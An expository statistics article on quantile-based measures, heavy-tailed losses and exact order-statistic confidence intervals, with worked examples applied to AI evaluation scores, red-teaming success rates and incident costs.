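# Distribution-free confidence intervals for quantile-based measures of AI capability and harm

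## What are quantiles, heavy tails and distribution-free confidence intervals?

A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of a distribution lies. The most familiar is the median, which has half of the distribution below it. Quantiles depend on how the values rank and hardly at all on how large the largest ones are, so they are commonly used for incomes, house prices and other quantities in which a few values are much larger than the rest. A confidence interval is a range that indicates how far off a quantile estimated from a sample may be. It is distribution-free if it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution behind the data.

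Such tools can help people who measure AI systems, because nobody knows the shape of the data's distribution beforehand. A model's scores on a set of hard tasks may bunch near zero with a few high values, and the losses from AI incidents may run from a few dollars to millions. Data can also be scarce. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make an AI system behave harmfully to find its faults, and each attempt may cost so much that a study ends with a few dozen observations.

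### Quantiles, spread and skewness

Let F(x) be the probability that an observation is at most x. The quantile function Q runs F backwards. For any fraction u between 0 and 1,

Q(u) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ u.

Q(0.5) is the median, and Q(0.25) and Q(0.75) are the lower and upper quartiles. The interquartile range, or IQR, is the width of the middle half of the distribution:

IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25).

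Bowley skewness measures how lopsided that middle half is:

Bowley skewness = [Q(0.75) + Q(0.25) − 2Q(0.5)] / IQR.

Suppose that seven incidents cost 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 200 thousand dollars, and each has a weight of one-seventh. The running total of the weights first reaches 0.25 at the second observation, where it is 0.29, so the lower quartile is 2. It passes 0.5 at the fourth observation and 0.75 at the sixth, so the median is 4 and the upper quartile is 12. The IQR is therefore 10, and Bowley skewness is (12 + 2 − 8)/10 = 0.6. It is positive because the upper quartile is 8 above the median and the lower quartile is only 2 below it. Bowley skewness is 0 when these distances are equal, 1 when the median equals the lower quartile, and −1 when the median equals the upper quartile. If the two quartiles are equal, as they are when 80% of the scores are zero, the IQR is 0 and Bowley skewness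 is undefined.

The mean of the seven losses is about 33 thousand dollars, which is larger than six of them. If the worst incident had cost 2 million dollars instead of 200 thousand, the mean would rise to about 290 thousand, while the median, the IQR and Bowley skewness would not change. This stability is the appeal of the quantile measures, but a reader who sees only these three cannot tell whether the worst incident cost 200 thousand dollars or 2 million.

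In very small samples, sample quantiles also depend on the software, because many programs interpolate between neighbouring observations using different rules. The default rule in the statistical language R puts the quartiles of the seven losses at 2.5 and 9.5, for an IQR of 7. *Exploiting the Quantile Optimality Ratio to Obtain Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* (Prendergast and Staudte, 2015) uses a rule that gives 2.17 and 11.17, for an IQR of 9. These differences shrink as the sample grows.

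### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if it produces extreme values more often than an exponential distribution does, so a few observations can make up most of the total. Each time a threshold rises by a fixed amount, the chance of exceeding it falls by the same proportion under an exponential distribution, but by smaller and smaller proportions under a heavy-tailed one.

Two heavy-tailed distributions recur in the literature. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. The Pareto distribution has a simpler formula. In its basic form, for x of at least 1,

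P(X > x) = x^(−a),

where a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. With a = 1, one value in ten exceeds 10, one in a hundred exceeds 100, and so on without end.

A Pareto distribution with index a of 1 or less has no finite mean. The mean of a quantity that cannot be negative equals the area under the curve P(X > x). The area from 0 to 1 is 1. With a = 2, the area beyond 1 is also 1, so the mean is 2. With a = 1, each tenfold stretch beyond 1 (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) adds about 2.3, so the total grows without limit. It grows even faster when a is below 1. When a is above 1, the mean is a/(a − 1). The quantiles exist for every a, since Q(u) = (1 − u)^(−1/a). For a = 1, the quartiles are 1.33 and 4, the median is 2 and Bowley skewness is 0.5.

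The table compares three distributions after rescaling each so that its median is 1.

| Distribution | Q(0.25) | Q(0.75) | Bowley skewness | Q(0.99) | Q(0.999) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 6.6 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Lognormal (standard deviation of the logarithm = 1) | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.33 | 10 | 22 | 1.6 |
| Pareto (tail index 1) | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 50 | 500 | infinite |

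The distributions in the table have almost the same upper quartile, but the value that one observation in a thousand exceeds ranges from 10 to 500. Bowley skewness increases down the table, but it doesn't reliably measure how heavy the tail is. *Mean skewness measures* (Arachchige and Prendergast, 2019) reports a Bowley skewness of 0.325 for both the lognormal in the table and a Pareto with tail index 4, although any Pareto tail is eventually heavier than any lognormal tail. When Q(0.05) and Q(0.95) replace the quartiles, the values are still close, at 0.676 and 0.680.

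### Coverage and width

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If a thousand teams each drew a fresh sample from the same source and computed an interval the same way, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value. That share is called the coverage. It doesn't apply to any single interval, which either contains the true value or misses it, and usually nobody finds out which.

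A confidence interval's width matters as well as its coverage. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value but is useless, and a very narrow interval may miss it most of the time. Prendergast and Staudte made good coverage their first goal and small width their second. This order is sensible because an interval's width means little until we know how often such intervals contain the true value.

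When a confidence interval has the right coverage, its width is informative. Lehmann and Paromau (2025), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, retrained machine-learning models hundreds of times with different random seeds and treated each score as one draw from a distribution. One model recognised characters from *The Simpsons*. Its mean accuracy was nearly the same whether the seeds varied the search for training settings (0.874) or the random alterations of the training images (0.872). But the intervals for Q(0.1), the accuracy that the worst tenth of runs fall below, were 0.870 to 0.873 for the search and 0.860 to 0.868 for the image alterations. The second interval is wholly below the first and more than twice as wide, so varying the image alterations made the poor runs both worse and less predictable.

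### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

The literature attaches the label "distribution-free" to intervals with quite different guarantees.

A distribution-free interval in the strict sense is exact, meaning that its coverage is at least the stated level at every sample size and for every distribution. Its endpoints are order statistics, which are observations picked by rank, such as the third smallest. The method works because a fresh draw from any continuous distribution falls below the median with probability one half, so the number of draws below the median behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. For other quantiles, the coin is biased. As *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) points out, the probabilities follow from the definition of a quantile and do not depend on the data's distribution. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis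 of complex systems* gives an example with 100 observations, in which the 85th and 97th smallest enclose Q(0.9) with probability 0.9523. That probability is the same for any continuous distribution, including the lognormal and the Pareto. For distributions with jumps, where observations may tie, *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) confirms that order statistics still yield valid intervals.

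In the looser sense, the interval is asymptotic: its coverage approaches the stated level only as the sample grows. Prendergast and Staudte start from the standard large-sample formula, which for 95% coverage is

estimate of Q(u) ± 1.96 × √(u(1 − u)/n) × 1/f(Q(u)).

Here n is the sample size and f is the density, which measures how thickly the values cluster around a point. The last factor, 1/f(Q(u)), is the quantile density, and it is large where observations are sparse. With 100 draws from the lognormal in the table, the formula gives a margin of about ±0.25 around the median of 1 and about ±2.1 around Q(0.95), which is 5.2.

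In practice f is unknown, so the analyst estimates the quantile density from the data instead of deriving it from an assumed distribution, which is why the interval is called "distribution-free". That estimate needs a bandwidth, a choice of how wide a neighbourhood to average over, and the best bandwidth depends on the unknown shape of the distribution. Prendergast and Staudte use the bandwidth that would suit a reference distribution of roughly similar shape, often the lognormal. *When large n is not enough* (2015), which has "distribution-free" in its subtitle, does the same. The method therefore still relies on some knowledge of shape, but only weakly, because a poor guess makes the margin of error less accurate without changing the point estimate.

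Lehmann and Paromau apply the label even more broadly, to exact intervals, large-sample intervals whose ranks are chosen by a normal approximation, and intervals from a bootstrap, which simulates new samples from the observed one. Only exact intervals have a guarantee at a sample size of 20.

Looser distribution-free intervals are still used because the exact method does not work for every quantile-based measure. It relies on a link between ranks and quantiles that does not carry over to differences between quantiles, a limitation that *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* acknowledges. The interquartile range (IQR) is such a difference, and Bowley skewness is a ratio with the IQR as its denominator. Intervals for these measures usually rely on an estimate of the quantile density.

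Both kinds of interval ordinarily assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (2024) relaxes this slightly for the exact interval for the median, proving its coverage for independent observations from different distributions, provided that they share a median. Independence is harder to satisfy. Lehmann and Paromau argue that repeated training runs can be independent if seeds control the only source of randomness that varies. But twenty attacks that a red-teamer reworked from one successful prompt resemble one another, so they hold less information than twenty separate attempts would. An interval that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow, even if it assumes nothing about the distribution's shape.

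### From Bowley to rquest

The measures are much older than the intervals. Francis Galton used the term "interquartile range" in a report published in 1882, according to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (I)*. In 1895, Karl Pearson proposed a measure of skewness, the gap between the mean and the mode (the most common value) divided by the standard deviation. The quartile version is named after Arthur Bowley. Pasquazzi (2025), in *Finite population inference for skewness measures*, found only the idea in the first edition of Bowley's *Elements of Statistics* (1901), in remarks on the wages of engineers in different branches of their union. The explicit formula is in the fourth edition (1920), but it may have appeared in one of the two editions between, which Pasquazzi could not obtain.

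In *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule (1927) divided by half the IQR, so that the coefficient could reach 2. Yule granted that this "would not be a bad measure" for someone already using quartiles, but regarded Pearson's as the only generally recognised measure. Yule also advised against using quartiles for quantities that move in jumps, because a quartile may then have no definite value. This warning applies to any AI evaluation that awards one of a few grades.

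In 1975, Hinkley generalized the measure by allowing other symmetric pairs of quantiles in place of the quartiles, and in 1984 Groeneveld and Meeden averaged over all such pairs. According to Arachchige and Prendergast, Staudte developed asymptotically distribution-free confidence intervals for this wider family in 2014. Prendergast, Dedduwakumara and Staudte (2024) released *rquest*, an R package that computes intervals for the median, the IQR, Bowley skewness and many related measures with a single command. They write that results are reliable even for moderate samples of more than about 30 observations.

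If that holds for AI data, a few dozen evaluation runs or red-teaming attempts would be enough to put valid margins of error on a median, an IQR or a Bowley coefficient. It will hold only if these measures suit the data and the samples are large enough. The measures may not suit an evaluation that records only a pass or a fail, or one where the harm that matters most lies in a single case that the median does not reflect. The samples may be too small once we count only independent observations.

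## When does the mean mislead, and when is it still needed?

The mean of a heavy-tailed quantity depends on rare large values that a small sample usually lacks. Consider 30 losses, in thousands of dollars:

1, 4, 6, 9, 13, 16, 21, 26, 32, 38, 46, 55, 66, 78, 92, 109, 129, 152, 181, 216, 260, 315, 385, 479, 609, 794, 1085, 1590, 2680, 7050.

The 30 losses are made up, not taken from real incidents. They are evenly spaced quantiles of a lognormal distribution with a median of 100, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. The k-th loss is Q((k − 0.5)/30), rounded. The sample therefore represents its distribution about as evenly as 30 values can, and a random sample will usually be less even.

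The sample median, halfway between the 15th and 16th losses, is about 100, and the sample mean is 551. The largest loss makes up 43% of the total. Without it, the mean falls to 327, while the median only falls to 92. Both means are below the true mean, which is 739. A lognormal distribution's mean is its median times e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here the median is 100 and s is 2, which gives 100 × e² = 739.

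Much of the expected harm comes from losses that 30 draws seldom include. In a lognormal distribution, the worst 1% of outcomes account for a share Φ(s − 2.33) of the mean, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 2.33 is its 0.99 quantile. With s = 2, the share is 37%. The worst 1% of losses start at about 10.5 million dollars and average about 27.5 million. Thirty independent draws miss them all with probability 0.99^30 = 0.74, and the sample mean is then 469 thousand dollars on average, more than a third too low. In the other 26% of samples, the sample mean tends to be too high, since a single loss of 27.5 million adds 917 thousand to the mean of 30 draws.

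### Why averages settle slowly

The usual margin of error for a mean relies on the central limit theorem. If the draws are independent and their variance is finite, the distribution of the sample mean approaches a normal curve as the sample size n grows. An approximate 95% interval is then the sample mean plus or minus about two standard errors, where the standard error is the sample standard deviation divided by √n. The theorem does not establish how large n must be for this approximation to be accurate.

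For the 30 losses, the sample standard deviation is 1,354, while the true value is about 5,410, four times as large. The interval for the mean runs from 46 to 1,057, which contains the true mean of 739. If we delete the largest loss, the interval becomes 106 to 549 and no longer contains the true mean. The large losses that raise the mean also raise the standard deviation, so a sample without them gives an interval that is too low and too narrow.

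A common rule of thumb treats 30 observations as enough for a confidence interval for the mean. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, contrasts it with a rule that Boos and Hughes-Oliver drew from simulations. They suggest n ≥ (5.66 × skewness)² for a nominal 95% interval to have at least 94% coverage. Skewness here is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, so unlike Bowley skewness it has no upper limit.

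| Distribution | Skewness | Draws needed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 130 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 6.2 | 1,200 |
| Lognormal, s = 2 (the 30 losses) | 414 | 5.5 million |

The last figure comes from stretching the rule a long way, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude. But large requirements do arise in practice. Owen cites e-commerce data for which the rule requires 114,000 observations. A stricter standard, which limits the error on each side of the interval separately, needs 4,815 draws even for the exponential distribution.

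Bootstrap methods help only partly. According to Owen, the version with better coverage gives long intervals that vary greatly in length, while the main alternative gives shorter intervals that often miss the mean. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes earlier simulations with 3 to 20 observations in which the first version covered the mean well, except on lognormal data, where its coverage was only about 90% at 20 observations.

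The lognormal has a finite variance, so enough data would eventually solve the problem. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 or less has an infinite variance, so more data may not help. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026), a study of regressions on trade data, calculates that as the sample grows, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals approaches 92% at a tail index of 1.8, 89% at 1.5 and 84% at 1.2. These figures are for a fairly symmetric case, and asymmetry lowers the coverage further.

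A distribution with a tail index of 1 or less has no finite mean to estimate. Brown and Tukey (1946) proved in *Some Distributions of Sample Means* that when tails are very long, roughly those with an index of one half or less, sample means become more spread out as the sample grows. The average of many observations is then less informative than a single observation. Analysts cannot check for this problem first, because Hawkins (1997) proved in *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?* that no procedure that eventually stops collecting data can decide with arbitrarily high reliability whether a mean is finite.

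### The impossibility theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for the mean exists at any sample size without some restriction on the distribution.

To see why, suppose that one incident in 1,000 is a catastrophe costing L, and that the other 999 follow the lognormal distribution above. Thirty draws contain no catastrophe with probability 0.999^30 = 0.97, and such a sample looks the same as one drawn from the lognormal distribution alone. Yet the mean is about 1.7 million dollars if L is 1 billion, and about 10.7 million if L is 10 billion.

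A method with 95% coverage for every distribution must have it for this mixture too. Catastrophes appear in only 3% of samples, so the interval must contain 10.7 million in at least 94.8% of the samples without one. Those samples look just like draws from the plain lognormal, so the method must give the same wide intervals for plain lognormal data. The argument works for any L, so there is no limit to how wide the interval must be, even when the data look ordinary.

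The theorem assumes that every distribution under consideration has a finite mean, that every number is the mean of at least one of them, and that a mixture of any two is also under consideration. If a method's interval contains the true mean with at least 95% probability under every distribution, it also contains any other given number with at least 95% probability. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, state the result another way, showing that if an interval is certain to be finite under even one of the distributions, its worst-case coverage is zero. This is true even if we include only distributions whose variance, skewness and all higher moments are finite.

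This does not contradict the central limit theorem, which concerns one fixed distribution at a time. For any given distribution with finite variance, the normal interval is accurate once the sample is large enough, but no single sample size is large enough for all such distributions.

Estimating the variance first doesn't solve the problem. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the same proof rules out a valid upper limit for the variance, and for the gap between the mean and the median. The median doesn't have this problem, because an unlikely outcome can move it only slightly. The one-in-a-thousand catastrophe raises the median loss from $100,000 to about $100,250, whatever L is.

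### What bounds on the data restore

A known limit on the possible values changes the situation. If every loss lies between 0 and a maximum c, an inequality due to Hoeffding gives a valid 95% interval at every sample size:

sample mean ± c × √(ln 40 / 2n).

With a cap of 10 million dollars and 30 observations, the margin is about 2.5 million dollars. The interval for the 30 losses runs from 0 to about 3 million dollars, which is valid but not very informative. Romano and Wolf constructed a valid interval for bounded data that becomes as short as the normal interval in large samples. The cap also changes the quantity being estimated. If a contract limits each payout to 10 million dollars, the mean payout is about 564 thousand dollars, while the mean loss is still 739 thousand dollars.

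When we know only that losses cannot be negative, half of an interval is possible. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, proved the validity of a test that gives a lower limit for the mean. To understand it, imagine a gambler who bets that the mean exceeds some value m. The gambler stakes a fixed fraction t of the current money on each loss x, so each loss multiplies the money by

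1 − t + t × x/m.

If the mean is m or less, the gambler has no advantage and should seldom become rich. The test uses the t that would have worked best in hindsight and rejects m at the 5% level if the gambler's money would have grown at least twentyfold. Choosing t in hindsight gives the gambler an unfair advantage, so the test needed a special proof.

On the 30 losses, the money grows twentyfold for every m up to about 209. We can therefore state with 95% confidence that the mean is at least $209,000, assuming only that the losses are independent and not negative. No such method can give an upper limit, which matters more for most safety decisions.

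### Error bars on small AI evaluations

Most AI evaluation scores have known bounds, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them, but the usual interval still fails when the evaluation is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines this problem for language models. These models are increasingly tested on specialised sets of only tens or hundreds of questions, because expert-written questions are expensive.

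One simulation used 100 true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in all. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

The standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and analysts substitute the observed rate for p. If a model answers every question correctly, or none, the estimated margin of error is zero. In the simulated set-up, every possible number of correct answers is equally likely, so with three questions, half of all data sets give a zero-width interval. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 50% with three questions, or 82% with ten.

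Rare harmful behaviour raises the same problem. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, 30 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.74, and in that case both the normal and the bootstrap intervals run from 0 to 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which includes every success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. After 30 failures it runs from 0 to 11%. In their simulations, coverage was close to the right level at every sample size for both the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals that started by treating all success rates as equally likely. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had close to the right coverage.

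Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works when its assumptions hold, as with thousands of independent questions. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

Their results are evidence against one formula for error bars, not against the mean. Most of their simulations use scores of 0 or 1, which have no heavy tail, and the Wilson interval applies only to such scores. For a pass-or-fail test, the mean is the success rate, which is what people want to know. The median is much less informative because it is usually 0 or 1.

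### The case for the mean

Prendergast and colleagues consider the median better than the mean at showing what is typical in skewed data, and suggest that means remain common partly because software for quantile intervals was hard to find. People who plan budgets have a stronger reason to use means, because total harm equals the mean harm per incident times the number of incidents. The total can't be calculated this way from the median.

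If 1,000 incidents a year follow the lognormal distribution behind the 30 losses, the expected total is 739 million dollars. Multiplying the median by 1,000 gives 100 million, so an insurer who charged the median loss would collect less than a seventh of the expected claims. Means also add across categories, so an analyst can estimate the mean for each kind of harm separately and sum the results. The median of a total generally differs from the sum of the medians.

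The median can also favour the wrong safeguard. Imagine one measure that halves every loss except the largest tenth, and another that prevents the worst 1% of losses altogether:

| | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 739 |
| Halve all but the largest tenth | 50 | 652 |
| Prevent the worst 1% | 95 | 464 |

The first measure is much better by the median, but the second prevents about three times as much expected harm. Cost-benefit analysis is meant for comparisons like this, and a median would leave out most of the harm that the analysis should include.

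Health economists have faced this problem for decades, because a few very ill patients account for much of the cost of care. According to *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, medical statisticians traditionally used rank-based methods for such data, but health economists widely accept that policy makers need the population mean. *Has increased clinical experience with methotrexate reduced the direct costs*, a comparison of treatments for ectopic pregnancy, explains that they need it because only the mean connects the cost per patient to the overall budget.

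This argument is sound, and it applies to AI incidents whenever someone must pay for them or decide how much to spend on preventing them. Those decisions depend on the true mean, but the sample mean can be an unreliable estimate of it. An insurer who charged 551 based on the 30 losses would still lose money on average.

### Reporting both, and robust means

One option is to report both the mean and the median. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a literature review, recommends this because a family may want the median while an administrator wants the mean. *Direct Public-Payer Costs of Dialysis Therapies in Greece* similarly describes patients' costs with medians and interquartile ranges, and uses means only for budget projections and comparisons with earlier studies.

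For the 30 losses, readers can see from a median of 100 and a mean of 551 that large losses dominate the mean, but they can't tell how much the sample has missed. A useful report would add an interval for the median and state the assumption behind any upper limit on the mean, such as a payout cap or a fitted distribution. It could also include expected shortfall, the average loss among the worst outcomes, though this also depends on the large losses missing from small samples.

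Another response is to estimate the mean with a method that depends less on single values. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys several such methods, including the median-of-means. The analyst divides the sample into equal-sized blocks, takes the mean of each block and reports the median of those means, so one enormous observation can distort only one of the block means.

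The median-of-means guarantee assumes independent draws and a finite variance σ². The mean of each block of m draws lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the block means can be further away only if at least half of the block means are. The probability of that is at most e^(−k/8), which falls exponentially as the number of blocks k grows. If the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, a weaker guarantee can hold, with an error that shrinks more slowly as data accumulate.

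Thirty losses are too few for median-of-means to help. A 95% guarantee requires 24 blocks, which leaves barely more than one loss in each, and with one loss per block the method returns the ordinary median of about 100. With fifteen blocks of two, the estimate is guaranteed with about 85% confidence to be within 7.65 million dollars of the true mean, a margin ten times the mean. The formula requires more than 20,000 losses to guarantee an error of at most half the mean with 95% confidence.

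The median-of-means' advantage over the ordinary mean also appears only at high confidence. If we know only that the variance is finite, the simplest bound on the ordinary mean's error is σ/√(nδ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The bound for the median-of-means is σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n). At 95% confidence the ordinary mean has the smaller bound, and the median-of-means bound becomes smaller only above about 99.4%.

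Both bounds contain σ, which is unknown, so an analyst cannot use either to calculate a confidence interval. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, define an "effective sample size" as the number of observations multiplied by a fraction that is small when rare values account for most of the variance. Thirty draws from the lognormal above have an effective size of about 0.4 at 95% confidence. Their intervals are valid when the effective size is large enough, but the analyst must assume a lower limit for the fraction, and they prove that the analyst cannot reliably use the data to replace that assumption.

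Discarding the largest losses as outliers would give a steadier average, but of a different quantity. Hammouda and colleagues make this point about insurance, where rare catastrophic claims are part of the insurer's portfolio.

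## How do ranked observations give an exact interval for one quantile?

An exact interval for the median loss requires only that the 30 losses be independent draws from one distribution. Unlike an exact interval for the mean, it needs no limit on how large a loss can be. The same method works for any other quantile.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose first that the distribution is continuous, so that no two observations tie. By definition, each draw falls at or below Q(p) with probability p. Let N be the number of draws, out of n, that do so. N then follows the binomial distribution:

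P(N = i) = C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. The formula contains n and p but not F, which is why the interval is distribution-free.

We can't observe N, because we don't know where Q(p) is. But we know how N relates to the ranked observations. X(r), the r-th smallest, is at or below Q(p) exactly when N is at least r. X(s) is above Q(p) exactly when N is at most s − 1. Therefore

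P(X(r) ≤ Q(p) ≤ X(s)) = P(r ≤ N ≤ s − 1).

For the median of 30 losses, N has the same distribution as the number of heads in 30 fair coin tosses. The probability of 9 heads or fewer is 0.0214, and so is the probability of 21 or more. The interval from X(10) to X(21) therefore covers the median with probability 1 − 2 × 0.0214 = 0.957. For these 30 losses, the interval runs from $38,000 to $260,000, and the true median is $100,000.

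Only the ranks of the largest losses matter, so an analyst can enter a loss as infinite when its size is unknown but certainly large. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) uses the median interval because some of its results count as infinite.

For other quantiles, only p changes. With p = 0.75, the interval from X(18) to X(28) has 96.8% coverage and runs from 152 to 1,590, which includes the true upper quartile of 385. It is much wider than the interval for the median because large losses are further apart. Each coverage guarantee applies to only one quantile, and covering many quantiles at once requires wider intervals.

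The sum must stop at s − 1, which is easy to get wrong. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting* adds one term too many and reports 92.3% coverage for the interval from X(5) to X(11) for the median of 15 draws. The correct figure is 88.2%, and reaching 92.3% requires an upper rank of 12. A tutorial from the University of Virginia Library (2025) on the heights of 39 spider webs derives the rule correctly but makes the same mistake in a final search over all pairs of ranks, where it gives X(13) to X(25) a coverage of 96.2% instead of 93.4%. The mistake is harmless there because the 25th and 26th smallest heights are both 38 cm.

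Several pairs of ranks may give at least 95% coverage. OpenTURNS's *Exact quantile confidence interval based on order statistics*, a page of software documentation, lists four rules for choosing a pair. For the median of 30 draws, three of the rules give ranks 10 and 21: minimise the distance between the ranks, allow at most 2.5% error on each side, or require symmetric ranks. The fourth rule is to choose the pair with coverage closest to 95% without falling below it. Ranks 6 and 20 or ranks 11 and 25 satisfy this rule, with 95.05% coverage. On the 30 losses, these two pairs give intervals of 16 to 216 and 46 to 609.

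The interval from 16 to 216 is slightly narrower than the one from 38 to 260, but an analyst must choose the rule before seeing the data. Trying several pairs of ranks and reporting the narrowest interval voids the guarantee. The simplest safeguard is to follow a published table, such as the one in the ISO standard *Statistical interpretation of data*, which lists the ranks for medians of 5 to 100 observations.

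### Why the coverage moves in jumps

Ranks are whole numbers, so only certain levels of coverage are available. These are the options nearest to 95% for the median of the 30 losses when the ranks are symmetric or nearly so:

| Ranks | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 22 | 32 to 315 | 98.4% |
| 10 and 21 | 38 to 260 | 95.7% |
| 10 and 20 | 38 to 216 | 92.9% |
| 11 and 20 | 46 to 216 | 90.1% |

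The exact method rounds coverage up to 95.7%, so its interval is slightly wider than a 95% interval needs to be. A normal approximation to the binomial can give coverage above or below 95%. *Directional Bias in Quantile SGD and Score-Inversion Inference under Dependence* (2026) computed the coverage of one such interval at 400 sample sizes between 200 and 200,000. The coverage error kept oscillating and shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. For the median, the formula implies errors of up to about 0.8 percentage points near 200 observations and 0.12 near 10,000, so the coverage error matters mainly in small samples.

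An analyst could reach exactly 95% by randomising, reporting the 95.7% interval with probability 0.87 and the 90.1% interval otherwise. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* notes that levels between the available ones require this kind of randomisation. Few readers would accept a margin of error that depends on a random draw, so most software interpolates instead.

Interpolation puts each endpoint between two neighbouring observations. For the 30 losses, a simple version moves each endpoint 13% of the way from the 95.7% interval to the 90.1% interval, which gives an interval of 39 to 254. *Calculating nonparametric confidence intervals for quantiles using fractional order statistics* gives a more refined algorithm for any chosen confidence level and reports accurate coverage in simulations.

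But interpolation doesn't guarantee coverage at the new level. The binomial gives the probability that the median lies between X(10) and X(11), which is 2.8%, but not where in that gap it is likely to be. For some distributions, a median in that gap is almost always in the part that interpolation cuts off. Zhang and Frey (2017), in *What Do Interpolated Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for Population Quantiles Guarantee?*, proved that the worst-case coverage is always either that of the inner interval, here 90.1%, or that of the outer interval without the more probable of its two end gaps, here 92.9%. An interpolated 95% interval is a reasonable approximation for smooth data, but if the guarantee matters, the analyst should use the 95.7% interval.

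### Ties make the interval safer

Many AI evaluations use only a few grades, so observations tie and the distribution function has jumps. The probability of a value at or below Q(p) may then be well above p, and the probability of a value strictly below Q(p) may be well under p.

The interval from X(r) to X(s) contains Q(p) if at least r observations are at or below Q(p) and at most s − 1 are strictly below it. Ties make both conditions easier to satisfy than they are for a continuous distribution. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) proves that coverage is therefore at least the binomial value, and equals it if the distribution has no jump at Q(p).

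Suppose graders score a model's answers 0, 1 or 2 for harmfulness, and the true shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The median is 1. With 30 answers, the interval from X(10) to X(21) excludes the median only if fewer than 10 answers score 0 or 1, or if more than 20 score 0. The probability that either happens is about 0.1%, so the coverage is 99.9% instead of 95.7%.

The interval must include its endpoints. A sample that matched the true shares would contain 12 zeros, 9 ones and 9 twos, so the interval would run from 0 to 1. Excluding the endpoints would exclude the true median, which is 1.

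### Upper bounds from the largest observations

For harms, people often want only an upper bound. The largest of n observations is below Q(p) only if all n are, which has probability p^n. The largest observation is therefore an upper bound on Q(p) with confidence 1 − p^n. The statistician Samuel Wilks published this one-sided rule in 1941. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that 1 − p^n ≥ 0.95.

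| Quantile | Observations needed | Chance that the largest of 30 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Q(0.90) | 29 | 96% |
| Q(0.95) | 59 | 79% |
| Q(0.99) | 299 | 26% |
| Q(0.999) | 2,995 | 3% |

Each step from the 90% to the 99% to the 99.9% quantile requires about ten times as many observations. The 30 losses are just enough for a 95% upper bound on Q(0.90), and that bound is the largest loss, 7,050. It is more than five times the true Q(0.90), which is about 1,300. The second-largest loss, 2,680, would be a much tighter bound but has only 82% confidence. The 30 losses give no 95% upper bound for Q(0.95) or any higher quantile.

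Wilks also studied how much of a distribution lies between the smallest and largest observations in a sample, the problem that *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* addresses. An analyst needs 93 observations to be 95% confident that these two values enclose at least 95% of the distribution. Engineers call such limits tolerance limits, and an upper confidence bound on a quantile is a one-sided tolerance limit.

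The rule is popular in nuclear safety, where a single computer simulation of an accident can take a lot of computation. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. But the maximum of 59 runs is usually well above Q(0.95). With a larger sample, the analyst can use the second, third or fourth largest value instead, which brings the bound closer to Q(0.95). Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured the improvement for a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the median bound for the lognormal distribution underlying the 30 losses.

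| Observation used as the bound | Observations needed | Average bound, normal (true Q(0.95) = 1.645) | Median bound, losses (true Q(0.95) = 2,684) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 2.31 | 9,300 |
| Second largest | 93 | 2.12 | 6,700 |
| Third largest | 124 | 2.03 | 5,700 |
| Fourth largest | 153 | 1.99 | 5,200 |
| Fifth largest | 181 | 1.95 | 4,900 |

Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their own reactor-safety code because the gains after that are small. With 153 losses from the heavy-tailed distribution, the typical bound at the same confidence is still almost twice the true value, whereas the average bound for the normal distribution is about a fifth too high.

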